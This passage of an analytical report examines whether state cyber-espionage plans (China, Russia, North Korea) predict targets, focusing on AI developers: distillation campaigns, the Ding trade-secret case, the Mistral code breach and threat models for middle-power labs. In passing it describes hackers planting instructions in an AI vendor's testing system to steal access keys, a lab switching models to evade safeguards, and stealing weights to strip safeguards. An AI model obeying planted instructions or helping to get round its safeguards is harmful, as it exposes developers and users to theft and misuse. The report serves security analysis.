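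The weapons list does not predict many of North Korea's victims, because the hackers choose them for their money. Recorded Future found that raising revenue remained the focus of the country's cyber activity in 2025. Cryptocurrency theft was the most consistent part of it, with 18 recorded incidents. In February 2025, hackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in the largest known theft, which the FBI blamed on North Korea.

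Sanctions help explain why North Korea needs the money, and some of it probably pays for the weapons on Kim's list. But neither the sanctions nor the list can be used to predict which companies will be victims. A company's cryptocurrency holdings are more useful for that, as is how easily one employee can be tricked into approving a transfer.

Even Andariel steals for money. It funds its espionage with ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until the owner pays, and has used it against American healthcare providers. According to the FBI, Andariel has sometimes carried out ransomware and espionage operations on the same day or against the same organisation. It also spies on medical organisations to a lesser extent, so when it breaks into a hospital, investigators may not be able to tell at first whether it wants research or a ransom.

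North Koreans also take remote programming jobs at foreign companies under false identities. They earn wages for the state, and some use stolen passwords to copy data and keep their access. In a related scheme, hackers pose as employers and trick job applicants into installing malware disguised as programming tools. Companies in any industry are exposed to the first scheme if they hire remotely without carefully checking who they are hiring.

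North Koreans who take jobs for the salary can also gain access to technology. In June 2025 US prosecutors said that someone involved in such a scheme had viewed export-controlled technical data at a defence contractor in California. The North Koreans may have chosen the contractor for its secrets, or they may have applied to many companies and happened to get a job at one with something valuable. Outsiders can't tell which.

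Recorded Future also reported on North Korean hacking in 2025, and few of the targets could have been predicted from Kim's list. It saw more intrusions at government, defence and IT organisations than in 2024. The hackers also targeted manufacturers, energy companies and telecommunications providers in Japan, Taiwan and the United States, which Recorded Future took as a sign of growing interest in industrial and strategic intelligence. They expanded in Central Asia, particularly Uzbekistan, and continued to spy on diplomats and officials in South Korea.

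### Russia and North Korea beside China

| | China | Russia | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the priority | Five-year plans, Made in China 2025 and articles about dependence on foreign suppliers | Sanctions, and Western lists of goods that Russia needs for weapons | Kim's January 2021 weapons list; the need for foreign currency |
| How specific it is | Mostly broad sectors, with a few named products | About 50 categories of goods | About half a dozen kinds of weapon |
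| How well it fits | Most known technology thefts match a plan, perhaps no more often than chance would produce | Closely for smuggled goods, less clearly for know-how | Every weapon has a counterpart among Andariel's interests, but most of those interests are not on the list |
| What it misses | Political espionage and commercial information such as prices | Governments, utilities and companies that help Ukraine; ordinary goods such as paint | Tanks and artillery; cryptocurrency companies, hospitals and employers of remote workers |

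The three columns rest on very different amounts of evidence. The Chinese column draws on hundreds of cases, the Russian one on about ten and some official statements, and the North Korean one mainly on a single warning about one group, Andariel. That warning lists the kinds of information Andariel wanted, but not how many organisations it attacked for each. If nine tenths of the victims worked on missiles and submarines, Kim's list would predict Andariel's targets much better than the count of six entries in 18 suggests.

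Researchers could settle that point by sorting defence companies by whether they make something on the list and comparing how often Andariel attacked each kind. They would need to account for outdated servers, since Andariel might break into companies that use them regardless of what those companies make. South Korean companies would be the best place to start, because South Korea makes most of the weapons in both groups and North Korea has spied on it for decades.

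## Have AI developers been priority targets so far?

AI has been a declared Chinese priority since July 2017, when the State Council published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. If such plans predict espionage, AI developers should have faced determined attempts at theft for years. Fewer attempts are known against them than against makers of chips and jet engines. Most of the known victims are American, and investigators have rarely shown that a government chose them as targets.

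### AI in the plans

The 2017 plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The State Council also acknowledged weaknesses in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, so a reader could treat the plan as a list of shortages as well as ambitions. The plan encouraged Chinese AI companies to buy foreign firms and open research centres abroad, much as Made in China 2025 had encouraged manufacturers to do.

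The AI Plus initiative, on which the State Council issued guidance in August 2025, mainly promotes the use of AI. It set targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. This part of Chinese policy creates little need for spying. A factory that wants software to inspect its products, for example, needs a cheap model that works well enough, and can often download one for free.

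The 15th plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the 14th, according to the economist Martin Chorzempa in the DigiChina forum. Paul Triolo, another contributor, calls AI the "organizing logic" of a broad industrial transformation. The plan includes large computing clusters, national collections of training data and closer coordination between the makers of models, chips and cloud services. It also proposes to "explore" artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

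Much of this concerns computing power. Kendra Schaefer, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, argues in the same forum that export controls have led China to try to get more out of the chips it already has. Judging by the plan, spies would therefore probably want chip designs, and software that makes thousands of chips work together, at least as much as finished models.

Russia's national AI strategy dates from October 2019 and runs to 2030. President Putin revised it in February 2024, and it now also describes a lack of computing power and skilled staff as problems. North Korea has published no comparable strategy, but its state media reported in September 2025 that Kim Jong Un had called for rapid progress in AI for military drones. Neither country's statements identify particular companies abroad.

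Most of the known attempts on AI developers began in 2022 or later, about five years after China declared its interest in AI. An exception came in 2020, when Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi broke into a British AI company. The delay is probably because developers had less worth stealing earlier. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, few companies had a large language model and few outsiders knew how useful one could be. The lead that American companies then opened up seems to explain the timing better than China's plan does.

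### Emails to a few chosen people

The best evidence that suspected state hackers deliberately selected an AI developer comes from a phishing campaign. In May 2024 Proofpoint reported that hackers had sent fraudulent emails to fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation. Proofpoint thought the hackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI. That October, OpenAI disclosed that the same group, which it suspected was based in China, had tried and failed to phish its employees.

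Hackers who email fewer than ten people have chosen those people specifically. These emails seem to have been aimed at AI technology itself, unlike the later ones to AI policy experts.

Proofpoint noted that the campaign came around the same time as news reports that Washington might restrict Chinese access to American AI models. It suggested that if China could no longer get the technology legally, hackers might target people with access to it. That would make the targeting a response to shortage rather than part of a plan. But the emails went out within days of the reports, which left very little time to react, so the hackers may have chosen their targets earlier for other reasons.

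The campaign is one case, and as far as anyone has disclosed, it failed. UNC6508 did break into research centres, but AI was only one of the subjects it searched for and may not have been its motive.

### Distillation, or access through the front door

The largest known effort to extract value from AI developers is distillation, which requires no break-in. A developer can open an account, question a stronger model and train its own model on the answers.

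AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a November 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They turned these into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Because they could reuse the answers, they no longer needed to query o1.

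Some companies allegedly do this on a much larger scale. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Chinese labs had held 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. That is about 1,500 times the number of examples in the Shanghai dataset.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" by Chinese companies. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, since at least late 2024. The targets were versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

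The companies allegedly chose which models and which skills to copy. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Alibaba used Claude and GPT-5 to improve its own model's customer service, while Moonshot concentrated on software engineering and mathematics. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Moonshot distilled 18 American models. If spies pursued an organisation this persistently for what it holds, it would be a priority target, but the pursuers here were commercial competitors.

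The evidence of a state role is weaker. The agencies believe the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld notes that this is an inference and that they present no direct evidence of state direction. According to CyberScoop, China's leaders tacitly encourage the practice but do not direct it. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, which fits the aims of AI Plus, but do not instruct companies to distil American models.

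However, some of those who used American models worked for the state. An earlier Reuters review, published in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), examined more than 80 papers and patents and found that Chinese military researchers had trained domestic systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models. The researchers published this work openly, which suggests that they did not consider it espionage.

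China rejects the accusation. When US officials raised it at talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to AsiaOne. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. PC Gamer reported in April that the Chinese embassy in Washington had called a similar White House memo "pure slander".

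The Chinese officials are right that distillation is standard. AI companies everywhere distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and the American agencies accept this as legitimate. CyberScoop adds that American AI companies face lawsuits from artists, authors and publishers over alleged training on their work without permission. But the agencies object more narrowly to training a competing product on another company's model against its terms of use while hiding who is asking. Whether that is also theft is for the courts to decide.

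Distillation and theft also produce different things:

| | Distillation | Theft of model weights | Theft of code and designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it yields | Answers that teach selected skills to another model | The complete model, possibly before its release | Methods for building the next model |
| What it leaves out | Part of the original's ability; anything unreleased | The training methods; later versions | A trained model |
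| When a better model appears | The developer can start again with the new one | The thief has to steal again | The methods may still work |
| Computing power required | Enough to train and run a smaller model | Enough to run the original | Enough to train a large model |

Distillation suits a company short of chips because it can produce a small model that needs little computing power, which the company can sell openly under its own name. A company that released a stolen model might have to explain why it resembled someone else's. Stolen weights are more useful to a buyer who wants secrecy. An army could run the model on its own computers, remove its safeguards and ask it anything without the developer seeing the questions. Distillation queries, by contrast, all pass through the developer's system.

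Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped China. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who wrote the April memo, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at blocking the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Shanghai researchers similarly worried that too much distillation would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

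All the models in the advisory are American, but the agencies were writing about attacks on American companies, so this doesn't show that Chinese companies ignored models from elsewhere. A Chinese company also wouldn't need to distil many of the French company Mistral AI's models, because Mistral has published their weights for anyone to download.

### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding worked for Google, the company he stole from, so he didn't need to break in or use a customer account. He joined as a software engineer in 2019, and from May 2022 he uploaded confidential files to a personal account. Prosecutors later counted more than 1,000. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that the files described Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that turns thousands of chips into a supercomputer.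 The files covered technology for training large models rather than model weights.

A young Chinese company called Rongshu offered Ding a job as chief technology officer while he was still at Google, and in 2023 he founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

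In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described the theft as being for China's benefit. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions but let the trade secret convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

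Unlike the other crime, economic espionage required prosecutors to prove that Ding intended or knew that his theft would benefit the Chinese state. Chhabria had ruled earlier in the case that they did not have to prove the state sponsored the theft, according to Courthouse News. He found the evidence insufficient even by this lower standard. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that nothing at the trial indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China "were affiliated with the government". Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

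On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Business Today reports that he was also fined $25,000, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the fine as $2,500. Ding was appealing his conviction in October, when the US government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the Chinese investment company MiraclePlus and three entities connected with MiraclePlus. The sanctions law covers anyone who takes part in or benefits from a significant theft of trade secrets, so the sanctions are not new evidence that Beijing was involved.

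Ding used Chinese policy as a selling point, emphasising in presentations to investors that it favoured AI. In late 2023 he applied to a talent programme run by Shanghai's city government and wrote that he would help China obtain internationally competitive computing power. He had finished uploading the files by spring 2023, so the application is weak evidence of why he took them. Like one of the engineers in the Micron case, Ding may have seen official enthusiasm as a sign that somebody would pay.

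The theft also began about five months before the United States imposed chip controls in October 2022, so the controls can't have prompted it, although they would have made the files more valuable later.

An analyst who compared cases with China's plans would correctly count Ding's case as a match, since every recent plan includes AI computing. But nobody has shown that a Chinese official wanted Google's files in particular, and Google was the victim because Ding worked there.

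### Mistral's missing code

Mistral AI has the best-documented recent breach of any middle-power AI developer. On 11 and 12 May 2026, criminals published tampered versions of software packages that Mistral's customers use to connect to its models. Mistral AI's notice, *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026), traces the incident to a compromised package from another supplier. Mistral found that the attack had affected one developer's device but not the company's infrastructure, and closed the investigation on 14 May.

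A hacking group called TeamPCP then offered to sell what it described as Mistral's internal code. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the group wanted about $25,000 for about 450 repositories, or folders of code, totalling around five gigabytes. The code was for training, adjusting, testing and delivering models. The group threatened to publish everything if nobody bought it. Mistral confirmed the tampering but said its core systems and users' data were unaffected.

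At first, outsiders could not tell whether the files were real. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* noted that no public evidence confirmed that they were. The hackers had a reason to exaggerate what they had, and Mistral to play it down.

On 17 September a new advertisement for Mistral's source code appeared on a criminal forum. The next day, *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reported that Mistral denied anyone had broken into its systems. The denial and the advertisement can both be accurate, because the code on sale looked much like the material from May, according to *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026). Someone may have been reselling old files, in which case counting the advertisement as a second breach would overstate how sought after Mistral was.

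Almost everything known about TeamPCP suggests that it commits crimes for profit. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) calls it a cybercrime and data extortion group, and the security company SOCRadar describes it as financially motivated. On 26 August, Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, whom they accuse of being core members. ThePrint reports that American prosecutors have indicted one of them. The allegations are of computer crime, and no government appears to have accused the men of working for a foreign state.

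The other victims also make it unlikely that TeamPCP singled out Mistral. The group broke into more than a thousand organisations and stole the login details of over half a million users, according to Australian police figures in Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026). Notebookcheck names OpenAI and the code-hosting company GitHub among the victims of the same campaign in May. GitHub lost about 3,800 internal repositories, more than eight times as many as TeamPCP advertised from Mistral. AI companies were still more exposed than shipyards, for example, because the group favoured software that AI developers use.

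The tampered Mistral package fits this account less well. CERT-EU, which handles cybersecurity for the European Union's institutions, lists the package under disruptive attacks but the wider campaign under cybercrime. The package contained a destructive component meant to work only in certain places. Thieves seeking money have little reason to destroy computers based on their location, so somebody involved may also have had a political motive. This does not show that a government ordered the attack.

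The public sale is the strongest argument against state involvement in the theft. An intelligence service that had ordered the theft would have kept the code to itself and would not have wanted Mistral to know it had been stolen.

But a foreign intelligence service could have bought the files afterwards through an intermediary, though no evidence shows that one did. The asking price was within the range that I-Soon charged Chinese security bureaus for breaking into a single email inbox. The available evidence suggests that Mistral was an opportunistic target, but its code could still end up with a buyer who would have considered it a priority.

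### Other middle powers

Few publicly known intrusions at AI developers outside the United States and China have been attributed to a state as firmly as MERICS required for its count. The intrusion by Li and Dong at the British AI company probably comes closest, but they allegedly also hacked for their own profit, and they have never stood trial. Few companies trained large models in 2020, so the victim may not have been the kind of middle-power AI developer that matters today.

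Later that year, the Dutch exposed a Russian intelligence officer. His case is firmer evidence that a state wanted AI secrets, although AI was only one of his interests.

Other countries have disclosed espionage, but against other kinds of victims. In April 2024, German police arrested three people suspected of passing technology with military uses, including research on ship engines, to China's Ministry of State Security. Japanese police reported in January 2025 that a hacking group linked to China had been seeking national security secrets and advanced technology since 2019. That July, Singapore's government said that UNC3886, a group Mandiant links to China, was attacking the country's critical infrastructure. South Korea's best-known espionage cases involve memory chips. These disclosures show that foreign spies are active in countries with AI developers, but not that they have targeted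 those developers.

American officials worried that G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, might pass American technology to China through its business ties. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. The officials' concern was that G42 might share technology willingly, so this case doesn't belong in a count of attempted thefts.

Official warnings about AI theft are more common than confirmed cases. In October 2023 the heads of the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand security services jointly accused China of stealing secrets in fields that included AI. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's MI5, said AI was among the fields where British companies were most exposed. GMA News reported that in April 2026 the US State Department ordered its diplomats to warn governments around the world about alleged Chinese theft from American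 AI companies.

It is hard to know how much weight to give these warnings. Security services may have secret evidence of attempts on AI companies, but they may also have listed AI because China's plans include it, in which case the warnings would not be independent evidence that plans predict espionage. The American advisory on distillation is more informative than the 2023 warnings because it identifies the companies accused, the models they used and when they began. A Canadian AI developer could learn from the 2023 warnings that its field interests China, but not whether anyone had tried to get into its network.

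### How little silence proves

Intrusions often take a long time to become public, so a lack of public cases is not reassuring. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of employees' discussions about the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff that April, but the public did not find out until The New York Times reported it in July 2024. According to the Times, executives had seen no need for an announcement, partly because they thought the hacker was a private individual. Google's report on UNC6508 took even longer to appear.

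Governments can be just as discreet, as the Dutch were about the organisations they warned about the Russian officer's network. A middle-power AI developer that received a similar warning might have good reasons to keep quiet, such as a funding round or a government contract. A small company might also never notice an intruder who copied files and left.

The lack of publicly reported intrusions is weak evidence that none occurred. Suppose there are ten middle-power AI developers, each with an independent 30% chance of a state intrusion over three years, and only one intrusion in ten becomes public in that time. Each developer then has a 3% chance of being publicly reported as a victim. The chance that none of the ten is reported is 0.97^10, or about 74%, even though foreign states would, on average, have broken into three of them.

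Someone who had thought this scenario and complete safety equally likely would still give the scenario a 42% chance after three years without a publicly reported intrusion. If half of all intrusions became public instead of a tenth, that chance would fall to 16%. The numbers are invented, but they show that how strongly a lack of reports suggests safety depends almost entirely on how often victims and governments disclose what they find.

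## When would a middle-power AI lab become a priority target?

China declared AI a priority in 2017 and has repeated the declaration since. It already applied in 2019, when hardly any lab outside the United States and China trained a large model, and today it applies equally to developers in Seoul and Paris. It therefore can't explain why spies would target one lab rather than another, or why they would start this year rather than last year. The explanation has to be something that differs between labs or changes over time.

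There are too few known cases involving AI developers to test a theory, so the conditions below are inferences, mostly from thefts in other industries and a handful of recent AI cases.

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, offer a starting point. They express how strategic a good or technology is as a product of three factors:

importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is economic or military usefulness. An externality is an effect that the firms or military units involved have no reason to take into account, such as the benefit of basic research to companies that didn't pay for it. Nationalization is the degree to which rival countries compete for that effect. Because the factors multiply, a zero on any of them makes the product zero. An army can't fight without small arms, for example, but most states can easily buy or make them.

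Ding and Dafoe wanted to help governments decide what deserves their attention, not to predict theft, but two of the features they say make an asset strategic are also reasons to steal it. These are a high barrier to entry, as with aircraft engines, and a supply that a rival could cut off and that has few substitutes. They stress that no technology is strategic in itself, because its value depends on the state's circumstances and aims. A lab could likewise become a target without changing anything it does, if a foreign government lost its usual supplier.

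### Something worth stealing

A lab is worth robbing for its technology only if it has something the thief's own developers lack. Most middle-power models fail this test for China. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较* ("Comparison of open-weight models") ranked models whose weights anyone can download. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, combines nine tests into one score:

| Model | Developer | Score |
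|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.AI, China | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral AI, France | 26 |
| K2 Horizon | Institute of Foundation Models, United Arab Emirates | 18 |

Mistral does better at programming, but its reported leads over Chinese models are probably too small to prompt an intelligence operation. When it released the weights of Large 4 in October, Mistral reported a score of 41% on a test of work in a computer terminal, against 40% for GLM-5.3. On a test of code quality, Large 4 scored 19.7%, against 19.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The company compared its model with Kimi K3, not with K3.1 Pro, which tops the table. Large 4 scored 51% at finding and fixing security flaws, behind two Chinese models with 56% and 57%.

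The methods behind Mistral's Large 4 might interest China more than the model itself. Mistral says that Large 4 roughly ties with GLM-5.3 on an index of coding agents while using 47% fewer tokens per task, and that its terminal score rose by 13 points after three more weeks of training. Chinese developers are short of chips and would like to know how to achieve such gains. There is some reason to doubt the efficiency claim, since LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) had called running costs the preview version's biggest flaw earlier that month.

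A lab that publishes its model weights can still have methods worth stealing. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that weights can reveal some of the ideas used to make them. But much of the know-how is in code, documents and people's heads, which makes it harder to guard than a file of weights. It is also valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power that language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months because of better algorithms.

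The lab must also have something the thief can't download, buy or distil. This matters especially for Russia and North Korea. Almost any lab has something that Russian and North Korean developers lack, but they can download Kimi or Mistral Large 4 like anyone else, so the relevant comparison is between the lab's model and the best free one. A closed model that would score 26 in the table is of little use to a thief who can download one that scores 46 for free.

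Chinese companies put great effort into distilling models they can't download. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges with its Claude models between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. Anthropic detected campaigns by seven Chinese labs, all against models on general release and none against its restricted Mythos models. The absence of campaigns against Mythos is weak evidence that nobody wants it, because a company can't distil a model it can't query. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* argues that the incentives to steal such models are strong.

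The clearest sign that unreleased models attract intruders is a campaign by a Russian-speaking criminal operation that Anthropic calls GTG-50020. It attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days, looking for a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes to the model, and all of them failed.

Zhipu, the Chinese company that trades abroad as Z.AI, was less persistent. According to Anthropic, it tried to distil the hacking skills of Claude Fable and gave up when the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to an older Claude and another American company's best model because they thought their safeguards were weaker. A company that can switch this easily has no single priority target, so a lab is in more danger if it has something that can't be obtained elsewhere.

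In other industries, spies have often targeted companies that lead a narrow field, and a middle-power lab is much more likely to lead a narrow field than AI as a whole. Anthropic describes a recent case in which a Russian-speaking group, probably working for the Russian state, stole the complete software development kit for a drone vision system. The group spent several days taking it apart and worked out the product's design, parts and dependence on particular suppliers, as well as details of a product the maker had not announced. The system was both military and specialised, so we can't tell from this case which of the two attracted the spies.

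### Customers, partners and countries

A lab that serves an army or a ministry can become a target even if its technology is ordinary, because its servers hold its customers' requests, which can reveal a lot. Anthropic found that two Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, were secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to its model, Claude. One user, probably linked to the Chinese army, had submitted surveillance footage of a single person from cameras in Chengdu. Another, an IT worker handling data from an agency tied to Russia's defence ministry, had exposed working login details for a government database. A spy with access to the servers of a ministry's AI supplier could read such material every day.

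Intruders also use one organisation to reach another, as APT10 did. Before its sweep of thirty companies, GTG-50020 planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system and extracted the vendor's access keys to several developers' models. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data for ransom, broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A lab that holds keys, data or weights belonging to a sought-after partner is therefore at risk, regardless of the quality of its own work.

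The lab's country matters too. Most of the drone thieves' other targets had some connection to Ukraine, so a lab in Warsaw probably starts with more Russian attention than an identical one in Santiago. Priyandita and Hogeveen (2025), in *State-sponsored economic cyber-espionage for commercial purposes*, report that the share of state-sponsored cyber incidents that affected private organisations in Southeast Asia, South Asia, Latin America and the Middle East rose from 40% in 2014 to nearly 60% in 2020. They think this may be because companies there now produce more knowledge worth stealing. If so, those companies were targeted more for what they had than for where they were. The rise may also reflect companies getting better at noticing intruders.

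These conditions don't all have to hold at once. A lab becomes a priority for its technology only if it has a capability that the thief lacks and can't get more easily another way. Few middle-power labs seem to meet that standard today. A lab with mediocre models can still become a priority because of its customers, partners or country, and that is probably the more common danger.

### Three invented labs

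The table applies the conditions to three hypothetical labs. Each cell gives what the state would probably want and whether the lab would be a priority or an opportunistic target.

| Lab | China | Russia | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company that releases its weights and trails the best Chinese models | Training methods, if they are unusually efficient. Opportunistic | Its customers' data. Opportunistic | Money, and wages from remote jobs. Opportunistic |
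| A lab that builds a closed model for a European defence ministry | The ministry's questions and documents; the model's weaknesses. Priority | The same, above all anything about Ukraine or drones. Priority | Information on weapons it is developing. Opportunistic in most cases |
| A public computing centre that hosts an American developer's unreleased weights | The weights. Priority | A copy that nobody can switch off. Probably priority | The same, or computing power to use or sell. Probably opportunistic |

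China could get most of what it wanted from the open-weight company without hacking. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought attackers at every skill level could exploit people, through recruitment or careless talk. A Chinese competitor could hire the engineer who designed the training, or listen to her conference talk. Criminals might still break in, as they apparently did to get Mistral's code, and a state could buy what they took.

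Mistral would become a more likely target if it built a model that beat the Chinese ones and held back the weights before release. It offered a preview of Large 4 about three weeks before publishing the weights. A thief has a reason to steal the weights only during such a gap. Three weeks is a short time to plan an intrusion, so the danger would come mainly from someone who already had access.

Even if the defence lab's model is an adapted version of a free one and no more capable, China and Russia would still want to know what the ministry uses it for and where it makes mistakes. An army that knows how its opponent's software misreads an image can try to deceive it. Zhipu could turn to another American model when Fable proved too difficult. But nobody else has the questions this ministry asks its model, so spies who failed to get them would have good reason to try again.

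If a lab supplied a defence ministry, the interest it drew from Russia, China and North Korea would depend on which ministry it was. Russia would care most about a ministry that arms Ukraine, and China about one that sends ships to the Pacific or works closely with the United States. If the customer were South Korea's defence ministry, North Korea would probably become the most persistent of the three in targeting the lab.

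Of the three, only the computing centre would clearly attract China for its technology, which belongs to an American developer. The developer keeps copies of the weights elsewhere, so a thief can choose the easiest place to steal them. As an invented example, suppose the developer has three sites, each with an independent 2% chance of a successful theft in a year. The chance of losing at least one copy is then about 6%. Adding a fourth copy at a centre with a 10% chance raises the total to about 15%. A thief who knew which site was easiest to steal from would start with the centre.

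Russia's motive would be slightly different. The group that stole the drone software used Claude at every stage of its operations until Anthropic cut it off. Spies who had lost their accounts that way would value their own copy of a model. North Korean hackers could use one too, but running it would take a lot of computing power. They might find it simpler to take over the centre's computers and make money with them.

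The centre could also quickly stop being a priority target. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that open-weight models lagged behind the best closed ones on hacking tasks by six to ten months in 2025, and by less in its newer tests. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* puts the lag at about four months. If that held for other skills, stolen weights would lose much of their value within half a year, and the centre would remain a priority only if it kept receiving new models. But AISI warns that open models may not repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in spring 2026.

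### Signs of a change

A lab can watch for signs that it has become a priority target, but a sign is useful only if it appears much more often at priority targets than at other organisations. If a lab believes there is a 10% chance that it is a priority target, a sign ten times as common among priority targets should raise that estimate to 53%, while one only one and a half times as common should raise it to 14%.

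| Sign | Worth as evidence |
|---|---|
| A friendly intelligence service warns the lab by name | Very strong, but rare. A warning to the whole industry is worth little |
| The lab expels intruders and the same ones return by another route | Strong, unless they are criminals who know the lab pays |
| Intruders search for one project or partner and ignore payment data | Strong |
| A few employees on one project receive carefully tailored emails | Moderate, and falling as AI makes such emails cheap |
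| The lab signs a defence contract, agrees to host a partner's weights or overtakes the best free model | Shows a new motive, not that anyone has acted on it. The lab knows the date in advance |
| Strangers scan the lab's servers or try stolen passwords | Almost none, because this happens to everyone |
| A new Chinese plan mentions AI | Almost none, because the earlier ones did too |

Sophisticated malware would once have belonged near the top of the table. Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, explains that investigators have treated it for decades as a mark of state hackers, but Anthropic no longer considers it reliable. One Chinese-speaking group it investigated included two undergraduates, and the group's AI tools found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in one month. The students were gathering information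 that matched state priorities, so they may have had a government customer, but their skill alone would not have shown it.

The contract and hosting signs are weak evidence of an attack but probably the most useful for planning, because a lab can tighten its security before it agrees to either. A repeat intrusion is less useful for planning because the lab has already been breached once.

### What if everyone can be attacked?

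The strongest objection to all of this is that cheap hacking makes the choice of target unimportant. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, set out the economics. Attackers used to choose between depth, which meant a lot of effort on one valuable victim, and breadth, which meant the same crude attack on millions. The reason lies in a simple equation:

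value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding a flaw and building the attack

Suppose ten labs use the same obscure program, and an attacker expects to make $2,000 from each. If finding a flaw costs $50,000, the attacker would lose $30,000, so they leave the labs alone. If an AI model can find one for $500, the attacker makes $19,500. Small organisations that were safe because attacking them was unprofitable then become worth attacking, and AI can adapt the attack to each one.

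Carlini and colleagues were writing about criminals and expected the models of early 2025 to add little for states, which already had the people and money they needed. That view is now out of date. The Russian group in Anthropic's report used AI to choose email systems to attack, send the phishing messages, rebuild any malware that security software had detected and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Anthropic writes that "everything connected to the internet is a potential target for exploitation".

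The tools are also improving fast. In tests by the security company Irregular, described in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of hard challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the hardest group, but few labs would want to rely on that limit lasting. Free models catch up within months, so anyone who wants these abilities will soon be able to download them.

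On this view, a ranking of targets only tells a lab whether spies will reach it on Monday or on Thursday.

The usual reply is that spying has always been limited by more than the ability to break in, because people also have to decide what to look for, understand what the hackers bring back and use it. In the operations that Anthropic studied, people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen material. The Chinese-speaking group aimed its automated tools at about fifty organisations around the world, but its members worked by hand only on victims inside China. The Russian group could scan dozens of organisations at once, yet it spent several days on one drone product.

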